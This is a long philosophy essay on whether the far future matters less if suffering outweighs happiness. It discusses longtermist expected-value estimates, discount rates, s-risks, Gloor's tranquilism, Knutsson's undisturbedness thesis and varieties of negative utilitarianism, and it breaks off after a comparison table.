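# How much the far future matters if suffering counts for more than happiness

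## The expected-value argument for the far future, and four ways to discount it

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast it with familiar calls to plan decades or perhaps a century ahead on climate change or poverty. Longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years away.

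Strong longtermism is a bolder thesis, which concerns the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or which career someone chooses. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) claims that in these decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. In the paper, the far future starts about a hundred years from now. The best-known practical conclusion is that preventing human extinction matters enormously, because extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent all later lives.

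Most versions of this reasoning give happiness and suffering equal weight. Asymmetric views give bad things more weight than good ones. Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering counts for more than adding happiness, or is all that counts. According to Lukas Gloor's tranquilism, an experience is as good as it can be if and only if it contains no craving for change. According to Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism, a frustrated preference is bad, but creating and satisfying a new preference does no good. According to the procreation asymmetry, adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse, but adding a happy life does not make it better.

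Someone who thinks suffering counts for more than happiness may well suspect that the far future matters much less than longtermists think. Whether they are right depends on which part of the longtermist argument this asymmetry affects.

### From a large future to a large expected value

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, starts from the observation that an astronomical number of people could exist in the future. It adds that all the consequences of our actions matter, and that the importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. The last step is that if some action makes extinction slightly less likely, it adds a slight chance that all those people will exist, and a slight chance of something vast can be worth more than a certainty of something modest.

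"Worth more" here refers to expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Let *p* be the probability that humanity escapes every risk of extinction, now and later, and so reaches its full potential, and let *A* be the value of the future if it does. Count every other future as zero. The expected value of the future is then *p* × *A*, and an action that raises *p* by a small amount Δ*p* adds

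Δ*p* × *A*,

the change in the probability of survival times the value of the future given survival. If *A* is large enough, a tiny Δ*p* suffices.

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, calls this the trivial model and thinks it too crude for setting priorities. It makes no allowance for partial success (a civilisation that lasts a thousand centuries and then dies out has still achieved something), and *p* covers all the extinction risk there will ever be, whereas our actions may affect only this century's share. His own model adds up the future period by period:

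*V* = Σ *P*(*t*) × *N*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*)

*P*(*t*) is the probability that humanity reaches period *t*, *N*(*t*) is the expected number of morally relevant beings alive then, and *Q*(*t*) is the average value of their lives during that period. The short formula is enough to follow the argument, but the longer one shows that *A* depends on both the number of lives and their quality.

Most published estimates concern the number of future lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts from roughly 10¹³ (10 trillion) stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, about the population of the Earth, the supercluster could hold 10²³ biological humans at once. His larger figure assumes simulated minds. A star's energy might power 10⁴² computing operations per second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷. On those assumptions,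 the supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives per century, so each second of delay in settling it would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives.

Bostrom argues that humanity should not rush to settle space, because the chance of ever doing so matters far more than the date. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause or prevent lasts years or decades. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

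Greaves and MacAskill use more cautious numbers. They give three estimates of the expected number of future lives, which already account for how unlikely the grander scenarios are. For each estimate, the table lists a set of assumptions that would produce it, the value of cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point, and the future lives gained per $100 spent on preventing pandemics.

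| Estimate | Expected future lives | Assumptions that would yield it | Value of the tiny cut in risk | Lives per $100 on pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | a 0.1% chance that biological humans settle the solar system | 10¹⁶ lives | 200 million |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | a one-in-a-billion chance of the same | 10¹⁰ lives | 200 |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | life on Earth only, 10 billion people a century for a million years | 1 million lives | 0.02 |

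The restricted figure of 10¹⁴ lives holds even if humanity isn't certain to last a million years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper derives the same figure from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, assuming ten billion lives per century.

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their comparison, which save a life for around $4000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Pandemic prevention saves far more lives per $100 on the main and low estimates, and slightly fewer on the restricted one. The last column of the table is less certain than it looks. It assumes a 1 in 22,000 risk that a pandemic causes extinction this century, and that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk by 1%. The risk figure is itself an average of two estimates that differ by orders of magnitude. Greaves and MacAskill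 admit that there is little objective guidance for such inputs, though they think that any set of numbers on which their argument fails would be unreasonable.

The largest and most speculative scenarios account for almost all of these sums. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. A 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years, set against a baseline of ten billion per century for one million years, raises it a hundredfold. Greaves and MacAskill give the two lower estimates partly because they have some sympathy with readers who find this reliance on speculative scenarios suspicious. In the same way, a small chance of an enormous population living in misery dominates the negative side of the sum.

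Extinction is the standard example because its effects would be lasting as well as large. The effects of most actions become harder to foresee over time, and in expectation they may fade away. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", which the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. The non-existence of humanity is the clearest case, since an extinct species has almost no chance of evolving again.

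### What makes the future worth protecting

A large number of future lives makes *A* large in magnitude, but *A* is positive only if the future is good on balance, which both papers assume in a sentence. Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worthwhile. He calls this a weak assumption, because people commonly suppose that even present lives are worthwhile and a civilisation capable of settling the supercluster could probably secure the minimal conditions for a life worth living. Greaves and MacAskill assume that people on average have lives of "significantly positive welfare". They later accept that if the continuation of civilisation were bad in expectation, reducing the risk of extinction would no longer be good. They argue that strong longtermism would still hold, because people could try to improve a long-lasting civilisation that will exist either way.

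There are two ways to doubt the premise. The first is empirical. Bostrom's second reason concerns what an advanced civilisation could do for its members, but a civilisation may have the means to give everyone a good life and not use them. The second concerns measurement. Two people could agree on every fact about the future, down to each hour of pleasure and pain in each life, and still disagree about whether the whole is good, because only one of them thinks the pleasures make up for the pains. More evidence about the future cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about axiology.

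An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse. It is separate from a theory of what one ought to do. A person can agree that one outcome is better than another and still think it wrong to bring it about, for instance because doing so would break a promise. Longtermists usually begin with a simple axiology called the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater the sum of lifetime welfare in it, with happiness and suffering measured on one scale. Lifetime welfare is how well a life goes, as a whole, for the person who lives it. The zero level is the point at which a life is neutral for that person. Lives above it are worth living, and lives below it are worth not living. The sum of welfare equals average lifetime welfare times the number of people.

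The position of the zero hardly matters so long as the same people will exist whatever we do, because moving it changes every total by the same amount. Once population size varies, it matters a great deal. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe a family of critical-level views, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold *c*. The value of a population is then

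(average welfare − *c*) × number of people.

When *c* is zero, this is the total view. If average welfare in a future is 3, a larger population makes that future better without limit on the total view, but worse without limit if *c* is 5, although nobody's life is any different.

Both views are additive, which means that each life contributes its own amount to the value of the world and the contributions are simply summed. Additivity is what turns a large population into a large moral stake, and not every axiology has it. Tarsney and Thomas give an example with ten billion people at welfare 1. One option raises them all to 2; another creates some number of new people at 1.5. On the total view the second option wins if the new people are numerous enough. On the average view, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, it never wins, since the average cannot reach 1.5 however many newcomers there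 are. (Their main result softens the contrast. If the world also contains a sufficiently large population that our choice does not affect, such as the animals and people of the past, the average view comes to agree with a critical-level view.)

An asymmetric view can also be additive. A very simple one counts every life below the zero level at its full negative value and every life above it as nothing. On this view, adding 10²⁴ happy lives does no good, but adding 10²⁴ miserable ones is 10²⁴ times as bad as adding one. Someone can therefore reject the positive half of the longtermist's sum and still multiply the badness of a miserable life by an astronomical number of lives.

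### Extinction risk, existential risk and s-risk

The differences between the terms for what might go wrong in the far future matter more than usual when the sign of *A* is in doubt. Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. Bostrom defines existential risk more broadly, as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Sittler points out that, in the terms of his model, this definition covers a low probability of survival, a population that stays small because humanity never spreads into space, and a low or even negative quality of life, for example under a stable global totalitarian regime. He adds that people sometimes say "existential risk" when they mean only extinction.

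An s-risk is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Sittler takes the term from Althaus and Gloor, who warned that continued human development could create suffering on that scale. If the permanent regime just mentioned made the lives of a vast population wretched, it would be both an existential catastrophe and a realised s-risk, without extinction. Extinction next year would be an existential catastrophe but would not itself involve astronomical suffering. The word "existential" does not obviously cover a civilisation that fills the galaxy and fulfils every hope for it, but contains a small minority in agony. Greaves and MacAskill list 10³⁶ lives for a biological humanity spread across the Milky Way, and a small fraction of that is still an astronomical number. The average quality of life in that civilisation might be high, so *Q*(*t*) would be positive and on the total view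 it would be among the best futures, but a person who thinks that some agony is beyond compensation would rank it among the worst.

### Four meanings of "discounting"

To discount an outcome is to count it for less than one otherwise would. The word is ambiguous in this debate, and the ambiguity is easiest to see by writing out what a single possible outcome contributes to the expected-value sum:

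weight for its date × probability × value

One way to discount the far future is to give later dates less weight. A second is to discount for improbability. An expected-value calculation already counts a one-in-a-million chance at a millionth of the value, so this means giving it even less weight, for instance by ignoring chances below some threshold. A third is to discount for poor foresight, by correcting the probability itself or our supposed effect on it, because we cannot tell what our actions will lead to or because some other disaster may end humanity first. A fourth is to discount an outcome because of its kind, holding that happy lives or satisfied new preferences have no positive value.

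Economists call the first of these pure time preference. It discounts welfare itself, so an hour of pain counts for less because it comes later. This is separate from the ordinary reason for discounting money, which is that later generations may be richer and an extra dollar does less for richer people. Derek Parfit illustrated pure time preference with a rate of 5 percent a year. At that rate, compounded annually, a harm one year away outweighs an equal harm two centuries away by a factor of about 16,000. Even a rate of 1 percent makes an endless future with a constant population worth only about a hundred years of the present.

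This would defeat the longtermist argument, which Greaves and MacAskill say almost requires a zero rate, but Bostrom thinks his conclusion can withstand some discounting. He could be right about a very low rate, or one that falls over time, but he is very unlikely to be right about a constant rate of the usual size. Settling space would not help because, as Sittler notes, a civilisation expanding in all directions can grow at most with the cube of time, and exponential discounting eventually outpaces that growth.

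Most moral philosophers nevertheless reject pure time preference, and Parfit's argument gives the main reason. He held that a difference in timing alone is morally neutral. Remoteness in time roughly correlates with facts that do matter morally, such as the fact that distant effects are often less certain. But because the correlation is only rough, it is better to count those facts directly than to apply a fixed annual discount rate. If two people suffer the same illness, equally severe and equally certain, one in 2100 and the other in 2300, a 5 percent discount rate makes the earlier illness count for roughly 17,000 times as much as the later one, although nothing about either patient explains the difference.

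Greaves and MacAskill list Henry Sidgwick, writing in 1890, and the economist Frank Ramsey, writing in 1928, among those who endorsed a zero rate. Economists today are more divided. In a survey Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of academic economists who specialise in discounting agreed with it. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta* (delta is the economists' symbol for the rate), Mogensen suggests that philosophers may have agreed on zero because they neglected agent-relative reasons, such as parents' reasons to put their own children first. If people have similar reasons to favour their own generation and its near descendants, some discounting might follow. Parfit had objected that such reasons don't justify discounting grave harms, and his objection has obvious force when the harm is severe suffering. Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that partiality would support a rate high enough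 to undermine longtermism.

Asymmetric views don't refer to dates, so a tranquilist or a negative utilitarian has no special reason to adopt time preference. At first sight, the same seems true of thresholds for small probabilities and doubts about foresight, which concern chances and evidence. All three discounts would in principle apply to future suffering as well as future happiness. Discounting by kind instead changes the value term, and can change it for good things alone. Bostrom illustrates how much value this can remove. If extinction were bad only because it harms people who already exist, and if those people had no realistic prospect of living to enjoy the settlement of space, the loss would be about 40 years of life for each of some six billion people. He puts that loss, which is far below 10²³, in the same range as world poverty or disease.

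His calculation leaves out all future lives, including miserable ones, whereas asymmetric views still count future suffering. So the question is which of the four kinds of discounting an asymmetric view supports. It may give a reason to count speculative far-future outcomes for less, or it may only remove the happy lives from the sum and leave the suffering at its full astronomical size.

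## Tranquilism as a scale of value

In *Tranquilism*, a draft he posted online for comment, Gloor (2017) ranks no experience above one that is free of craving. His theory is about single moments of experience, so it takes some extra assumptions to apply it to the value of a whole future and conclude, against the longtermist argument, that the joy in the far future adds nothing to that value.

### Two scales for the same experiences

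Hedonists hold that pleasant experience is good for a person and unpleasant experience is bad. They arrange experiences along a line from agony through a neutral middle to bliss. In *Narrow Hedonism*, Tännsjö (2007) defends a version in which a creature's total experience at a given time puts it at a certain hedonic level, which depends on how its whole situation feels to it. On this view, however good someone feels, feeling even better would be an improvement.

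Gloor agrees that people can rank experiences by how pleasant they are, but he denies that this ranking measures how valuable the experiences are. His own scale, which he calls "homogenous", has an optimal state at the top, and every other state falls short of it to some degree. The scale has no positive half, so it has no neutral zone either. A meditator at peace, a player absorbed in a video game and someone feeling intense pleasure are all at the top, provided that none of them feels any need to change their current experience. A hedonist would place the meditator and the player well below the person feeling intense pleasure.

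Pleasure still matters a great deal on this view, but as a means. Gloor observes that in everyday life something is almost always slightly wrong, such as a tight shoe, an itch, boredom or a worry. When pleasure fills a person's attention, these irritations disappear from consciousness. He thinks this may be why people take pleasure to be the mirror image of suffering. He also quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who suspects that the states we call neutral are often mildly unpleasant ones we have learned to live with. If Metzinger is right, people who compare pleasure with a "neutral" state are often comparing it with slight discomfort, and a tranquilist can agree that pleasure is better than that.

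### What counts as a craving

A craving, in Gloor's sense, is a consciously felt need to change something about the present experience. It can start from something absent, as when a smoker imagines the rush of a cigarette, or from something present and unwelcome, as when a shoe pinches. Under tranquilism, a stronger craving makes a moment worse. At the extreme, someone in terrible pain wants the whole experience to end, whatever it takes.

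Gloor distinguishes preferences from cravings, treating a preference as an abstract construct that represents what a person would choose if she saw all the options. She still has her preferences in dreamless sleep, and she may not know whether the world satisfies them. A craving exists only while she feels it, and it is never satisfied while it lasts because it consists in the feeling that things need to be otherwise.

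Gloor uses "desire" for a preference that has become conscious and can guide action. Some desires, such as wanting a university degree, come from reflection on one's goals, and a person can act on these without discomfort. Cravings are visceral, need-based desires that arise whether or not they serve the person's goals. The two kinds often conflict, as when someone who has decided on reflection to stop drinking still craves a drink.

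A craving can be relieved by something other than the thing craved. In one of Gloor's examples, someone at work longs to be at the beach, then forgets about it during an enjoyable conversation with a colleague. He may still have an unsatisfied preference for the beach, but the craving has gone, and on Gloor's account nothing is wrong with the moment any more. Gloor finds support for this in how people behave. They treat a headache with television or an early night, and they deal with a craving for alcohol in much the same way, by finding other company or amusement. He concludes that when need drives us towards pleasure, we want to get away from how things feel now, just as we do when we flee from pain.

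A simple formalisation, which is not Gloor's own, makes the contrast with hedonism easier to see. Let *c*(*m*) be the combined strength of the cravings in a moment *m*, with zero for a moment that has none. The value of the moment is then

*v*(*m*) = −*c*(*m*).

This value is never above zero, and it has no lower limit because the definition doesn't limit how strong a craving can be. The formula assumes a little more than Gloor does. He says only that stronger cravings are worse, while using numbers also requires assuming how much worse they are. The figures below are invented for illustration.

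| Moment | Hedonist value | Strength of craving | Tranquilist value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecstatic at a concert, no craving | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ecstatic at the concert, but slightly bothered by the heat | +9 | 1 | −1 |
| Absorbed in a quiet task, no craving | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Thirsty on a long walk | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Severe pain | −100 | 100 | −100 |

Hedonists and tranquilists agree about thirst and pain but disagree about the ecstatic person who is slightly too hot. A hedonist thinks she is much better off than the person at the quiet task, and a tranquilist thinks she is a little worse off. Gloor could reply that real ecstasy would stop her noticing the heat, and often it would. But if it doesn't, his definition puts her below the top of the scale, however great her joy.

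### Gloor's test cases

Gloor's main thought experiment concerns someone lying half-asleep at three in the morning, warm, not thirsty and with no reason to get up soon. She learns that she could have the most intense pleasure of her life if she left her blankets and walked through the cold for a minute. The pleasure would last two hours, and she would have forgotten all of it by the next time she woke. She might go because experiencing a lot of pleasure is one of her goals, or because she starts to imagine it and begins to crave it. Gloor thinks that if neither is true, it is perfectly acceptable for her to stay where she is. A hedonist has to say that she is giving up something enormously better to avoid a minute of cold.

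The case is somewhat persuasive, but much of its appeal may come from the details. She is drowsy, and because she will remember nothing, the pleasure cannot leave her with a fond memory. We are also judging what she may choose for herself, and people may turn down real benefits. A case in which someone else chooses avoids these problems. Suppose a nurse can give a sleeping patient either a mildly pleasant dream or a rapturous one. They cost the same, the patient will forget either one, and neither contains any craving. On Gloor's scale, the nurse has no reason to prefer one dream to the other. Many people will readily judge that the rapturous dream is better and that she should give the patient that one.

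Gloor answers such comparisons with the example of pizza and potatoes. He admits that most people enjoy pizza more, but argues that someone who fully enjoys their potatoes, and isn't thinking of pizza, finds nothing missing from the meal. The comparison requires an observer who looks at both meals from outside, and there is no such observer during the meal. Gloor likens this to a common objection to John Stuart Mill's view that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. The objection is that the fool's ignorance shouldn't count against his happiness, since it doesn't bother him.

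The analogy is weaker than it looks. Hedonists can ignore Socrates' superior understanding because it may make no difference to how his experience feels, whereas the extra pleasure of the pizza is part of how eating it feels. Gloor says that a difference in pleasure is as irrelevant as a difference in endorphins, but people feel pleasure and don't feel endorphin levels as such. He has shown that the potato-eater has no complaint. A hedonist can accept that and still think the meal could have been better for her.

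Peak experiences are a stronger form of the same objection. Gloor's examples include a parent holding a newborn child for the first time and an athlete winning a world championship after a lifetime of training. He replies that these moments bring together the meaning of a whole life. If the athlete's memories were fake and the victory a trick, the experience would lose much of its appeal, and what remained would be like the choice between pizza and potatoes again. This is a good reason to think we value the victory itself as well as the feeling. But Gloor says only that the experience may lose "a substantial portion" of its appeal, and he and the hedonist still disagree about the rest.

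Pain asymbolia is a rare condition in which people say that they feel pain but are not bothered by it. If it works as reported, and if we have no reason to prevent such pain, then what makes ordinary pain bad is the need for it to stop. Gloor takes the condition as support for tranquilism. It counts against the idea that the bare sensation of pain is bad, but few hedonists need that idea. They can say that these patients have the sensation without the unpleasantness, and that the unpleasantness is what makes pain bad. The condition also provides no evidence about whether joy is better than calm.

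Early readers of the paper raised the case of anticipation. Someone planning a holiday enjoys picturing something she does not yet have, so she seems to have a craving that feels good. Gloor replies that she has no craving, because she feels no need to exchange her present mood for another. He treats depression similarly. A severely apathetic person may do nothing to change her state, but she still urgently wants to feel different, and Gloor says that otherwise we would not call the feeling bad.

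Both replies are believable, but together they may make the theory true by definition. If a pleasant longing never counts as a craving, and every bad feeling must contain one, then "craving" comes close to meaning "whatever feels bad". A hedonist could then accept everything Gloor says about the lower half of the scale. Gloor similarly admits that some hedonists might agree with most of his descriptions of the mind and still hold that being very happy is better than being a little happy. He also accepts that tranquilism may be less attractive to people who often feel driven by pleasant anticipation or who seldom have strong cravings.

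### Whether one craving-free moment can be better than another

The hedonist's best objection is that quiet contentment and great joy can both be free of craving, but the joy seems better. Gloor thinks the value of an experience depends on what it is like from the inside, and the two feel different. It is hard to see why a felt need for change should affect that value but felt joy should not.

Gloor considers whether happiness might contain an urge to stay in the present state, if suffering contains an urge to leave it. He answers that people rarely fight off sleep to prolong the contentment that sleeping pills produce, so some happy states contain no such urge. But the hedonist needs only some craving-free moments to be better than others, which can be true even if some happy states lack this urge.

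One response is to deny that joy feels better than an undisturbed state. Knutsson (2022) defends this view in a draft, *Undisturbedness as the hedonic ceiling*, which argues that no experience has a higher hedonic level than an undisturbed one. An undisturbed experience, in his sense, is free of more than a hundred kinds of unpleasant feeling, from nausea and grief to boredom, effort and the sense that something ought to be better. His claim is about how experiences feel, not about their value. If it is true, however, a hedonist would end up with Gloor's scale without giving up hedonism, because no experience would fall on the positive half of the hedonist's own scale. Roger Thisdell, a meditation teacher whom Knutsson quotes, would number hedonic levels from zero downwards, with zero for complete undisturbedness and potentially no lower limit.

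Knutsson offers several reasons to take the idea seriously. It seems to him that differences in how good experiences feel always correspond to differences in how much disturbance they contain, and when he introspects he finds nothing positive beyond the absence of disturbance. He also thinks the idea can explain why people seem to chase pleasure, since they may be trying to escape boredom, frustration and unpleasant wants.

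The idea goes back to Epicurus, one of whose maxims begins "The limit of pleasure is reached with the removal of all pain". The usual objection is nearly as old. Knutsson takes a modern version from Tim O'Keefe's introduction to Epicureanism, in which someone who is already hydrated, full and warm greatly enjoys a chocolate bon-bon, and so surely feels more pleasure than before.

Knutsson replies that a person can be hydrated, full and warm and still be bored, tense or worried. A convincing counterexample needs one experience with no disturbance and another that feels better, and both are hard to find together. An ordinary calm moment is easy to compare with a joyful one, but it probably contains some disturbance. Deep meditation is a stronger candidate, but few people reach it and fewer can reliably compare it with other experiences. Chocolate also normally relieves some small dissatisfaction.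 Because it nearly always makes us feel better, we may wrongly think it would improve even a perfectly untroubled moment.

The most difficult objection that Knutsson discusses came from two of his correspondents. If people do overlook faint disturbances when they introspect, a moment that seems untroubled must lie only just below the ceiling. Great joy feels far better than such a moment, so it should lie above the ceiling. Knutsson questions whether anyone can measure the sizes of these gaps, and suggests that a substantial disturbance can escape notice. He adds that some people who have come close to undisturbedness describe it as the best they have ever felt. One of them, Thisdell, agrees in a conversation that Knutsson (2023) published that no other experience of his felt better, including those on a drug known for its blissful effects.

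This may be enough for Knutsson's stated aim, which is only to show that the idea is a reasonable contender, but it is weak support for leaving all happiness out of the value of the future. If large disturbances can go unnoticed, hardly any report of joy could count against the claim. The reports he collects come from a handful of people, and they vary. Thisdell says he finds some disturbance in every experience, while another person says he sometimes notices none in meditation.

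Knutsson's defence also differs from Gloor's. Gloor accepts that pizza gives more pleasure than potatoes but denies that the difference always matters, whereas Knutsson doubts that anything feels better than the complete absence of disturbance. A tranquilist who finds Knutsson's claim too doubtful can use Gloor's defence instead, but then has to explain how one experience can be more pleasant than another without being more valuable.

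### Ranking unconsciousness with contentment

The comparisons so far have been between experiences, while the longtermist argument depends on whether there will be any experiences at all. Gloor acknowledges that his definition doesn't cover the value of unconsciousness, but he thinks "a straightforward extension" puts it among the best states, as good as contentment. He intends this to apply to death and never being born too.

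Gloor's argument comes from Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to us because it is not present while we exist, and we no longer exist once it is. Critics usually reply that death can be bad without being painful, because it deprives people of good experiences they would have had. Gloor thinks this reply works against a hedonist, who believes there are positive experiences to lose, but fails against a tranquilist, for whom the best experience is one with nothing wrong in it. If something is a problem only when someone experiences it as one, then unconsciousness cannot be a problem, since nobody experiences it.

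That premise does more work than the word "straightforward" suggests. Gloor's definition puts experiences in order, and it would put them in the same order if each were worth some fixed amount *k* more:

*v*(*m*) = *k* − *c*(*m*)

Contentment would still be the best state, and only craving would make an experience fall short of it. But if *k* is positive, each contented moment adds *k* to the value of the world, and a planet of contented people is better than an empty one. Only the Epicurean premise sets *k* at zero. As with the zero level on the total view, the choice of *k* matters only when our decision affects how many experiences there will be.

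Gloor argues for this step, but a person could accept his whole account of craving and still reject it. She might say that the unborn miss nothing but that the world is still better with contented people in it. In his conversation with Thisdell, Knutsson raises the related difficulty that an unconscious person has no experience, so it is unclear where she belongs on any scale of how experiences feel. He does not think "neutral" is the right word for her. Introspection cannot help here, because there is nothing to introspect. Gloor notes that hedonists have the same difficulty, since they too add a separate value judgement when they equate unconsciousness with a neutral experience.

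### How far the Buddhist and Epicurean traditions support it

Gloor's other main source is Buddhism. *The Cessation of Suffering and Buddhist Axiology* (Breyer 2015) argues that, for at least the Pāli Buddhist tradition, the cessation of suffering is the only intrinsic good. Breyer calls this the Nirodha View, after the Pāli word for cessation, and suggests that non-Buddhists should take it seriously too.

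Contestabile (2010), in *On the Buddhist Truths and the Paradoxes in Population Ethics*, restates the Noble Truths in terms of preferences. Suffering comes from frustrated preferences, and people can end it by no longer forming preferences. This brings him closer to Fehige's antifrustrationism than to Gloor, who distinguishes cravings from preferences. Nirvana is complete freedom from frustration, and in his view it resembles non-existence insofar as the ego is dead.

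Contestabile uses this to explain different reactions to the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Even very happy lives usually contain at least one frustrated preference, so on a purely negative scale a population of very happy people is worse than no population. Most people find this absurd. He thinks a Buddhist need not find it absurd, because our intuitions depend on our interests. Someone who wants life to continue and expand is repelled by an empty world, whereas someone whose main interest is to end suffering associates the end of the self with liberation.

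Gloor takes the existence of these traditions as evidence that tranquilism is not inherently counterintuitive, since hundreds of millions of people have grown up with similar ideas. That seems fair, but if Contestabile is right that intuitions follow interests, a Buddhist's comfort with non-existence is no better evidence than a hedonist's horror of it.

The traditions are not unanimous either. *Beyond the removal of suffering* (2017), written by a Buddhist, doubts that the end of suffering is the only thing worth striving for and treats the joys of household life as worthy. Baker's *Theravāda Buddhism, Finite Fine-grainedness, and the Repugnant Conclusion* treats awakening as a good for the person who attains it, though one with unusual properties. Contestabile's own *Negative Utilitarianism and Buddhist Intuition* attributes the idea that non-existence is a perfect state only to some forms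 of Buddhism.

Rebirth complicates the comparison further. *Buddhism and Utilitarianism* describes the final aim of early Buddhist practice as including liberation from the round of rebirth, so on the traditional picture a person does not reach it simply by dying. The essay does support Gloor on new lives. Buddhist ethics starts from the problem of suffering rather than from a good to maximise, and the essay suggests that Buddhists would find it alien to create new beings so that they too could overcome suffering.

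Knutsson (2019) defends an Epicurean view that goes further than Gloor's. He holds that tranquillity and painlessness are better than kinetic pleasures (roughly, active enjoyment or stimulation), which have no value or even negative value. Gloor, by contrast, would put a thrill free of craving at the top of the scale, alongside tranquillity.

### Adding moments across people

Suppose we accept that *k* is zero. We can now value each moment in a possible future, but to value the future as a whole we need a rule for combining the moments. The obvious one is to add them up, over every moment of every life:

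*V* = −Σ *c*(*m*)

Gloor does not argue for this rule, and he says in a note that tranquilism evaluates single moments, not whole lives. He does write that an empty world is in a sense better than one with many happy beings and a few suffering ones, but this claim doesn't require adding up value across moments. If unconsciousness is as good as contentment, replacing every experience in the populated world with unconsciousness makes some moments better and none worse.

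The choice of rule matters once both futures contain suffering. Suppose one future contains a single person who has one moment with a craving of strength 1,000, and another contains a million people who each have one moment with an itch of strength 1. Adding up the suffering makes the second future a thousand times as bad, while judging each future by its worst moment makes the first one worse. Both rules fit Gloor's definition. Contestabile sees a similar gap in the Buddhist scale, which ranks an empty population above any other but does not settle which of two inhabited ones is better.

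Adding up moments also gives ordinary lives a negative value. Gloor thinks that moments with nothing bothersome in them are rare, and on his scale joy never makes up for the rest. Even a long, happy life with the usual thirst, boredom and sore feet is therefore worth less than zero. If an average life is worth −5 in some unit, then 10²⁴ such lives, the main estimate of Greaves and MacAskill, are worth −5 × 10²⁴. The value of this future is at least as large in magnitude as the one longtermists describe, but negative. A person who judged futures by their worst moment would be far less sensitive to the number of lives. Tranquilism therefore gives the far future astronomical weight only when combined with a rule for adding moments, which tranquilism itself doesn't provide.

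### What tranquilism leaves to other values

Gloor presents tranquilism as a building block for larger moral views. It is a theory of how good or bad experiences are, and he repeatedly says that other things may matter too. People care about accomplishments, helping others and the state of the world, and a tranquilist may hold that achieving such goals is valuable in itself. Gloor would use this to avoid the conclusion that, to prevent small amounts of suffering, it is right to kill happy people who want to go on living. He allows that considerations such as these people's goals can override the tranquilist ranking of an empty world.

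Gloor thinks the position is different for people who do not yet exist. It is unclear whether we should count goals that someone will have only if we create her, and some of the beings we could create may be able to suffer but not to form goals. He finds it plausible that tranquilism should guide us here. Tranquilism implies that nobody is worse off for not being born, and that creating new happy beings is never intrinsically valuable.

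That verdict holds if experience is all that matters in a new life, but it is less secure if other things matter too. If winning the championship is good in itself, as Gloor's reply about peak experiences allows, then a future full of such achievements might be good on balance even though none of its joy counts. Tranquilism excludes happiness from the value of the future, but not other possible goods. To exclude those too, one needs a view that denies intrinsic positive value altogether, like those Ajantaival explores in *Minimalist Axiologies*, or at least Fehige's view of new preferences.

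## How much suffering outweighs happiness

Under tranquilism, joy has no value in itself. Many people who care most about suffering still think happiness is good, but they think it takes a great deal of happiness to make up for suffering, or that no amount could make up for the worst kinds. Nearly any future with 10²⁴ lives would contain a lot of both, so its value depends on how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering, and on whether any amount can.

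The modern debate began when Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", and least of all one person's pain by another's pleasure. He thought we should demand the least avoidable suffering for everyone instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. R. N. Smart, who named this idea negative utilitarianism in 1958, objected that it would justify destroying the world. Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) reports that Popper supposed this would follow if his principle were a criterion of right action, but said he had meant it as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Magnus Vinding's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, accuses Ord of misleading readers about both Popper's views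 and negative utilitarianism. Popper's sentence about pain and pleasure can mean that pleasure has no value, that it has some value but never enough to outweigh pain, or that it can outweigh all but the worst pains.

### Four views, from strongest to weakest

Let *H* be the total happiness in an outcome and *S* the total suffering, both as positive amounts. A classical utilitarian values the outcome at *H* − *S*. Ord sorts the alternatives into four types by how far they depart from this view.

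On the suffering-only view, which Ord calls absolute negative utilitarianism, the value is −*S*. Knutsson and Vinding describe it as an impartial view concerned only with minimising suffering or ill-being. Lexical negative utilitarians allow that happiness is good, but they compare outcomes by *S* first and consider *H* only if there is a tie. A lexical threshold view gives this absolute priority only to suffering beyond a certain point. If *E* is the suffering beyond that point and *M* is the milder remainder, its holders compare *E* first and, if there is a tie, *H* − *M*. On what Ord calls weak negative utilitarianism, suffering counts for more than happiness at some rate of exchange. In the simplest case, the rate is a fixed number *w*, greater than 1, and the value is *H* − *wS*.

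| View | How it ranks outcomes | Can happiness outweigh a pinprick? | Can happiness outweigh extreme agony? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-only | −*S* | No | No |
| Lexical | less *S*; if equal, more *H* | No | No |
| Lexical threshold | less *E*; if equal, more *H* − *M* | Yes | No |
| Fixed ratio | *H* − *wS*, with *w* > 1 | Yes | Yes, at *w* to 1 |
| Classical utilitarian | *H* − *S* | Yes | Yes, at 1 to 1 |

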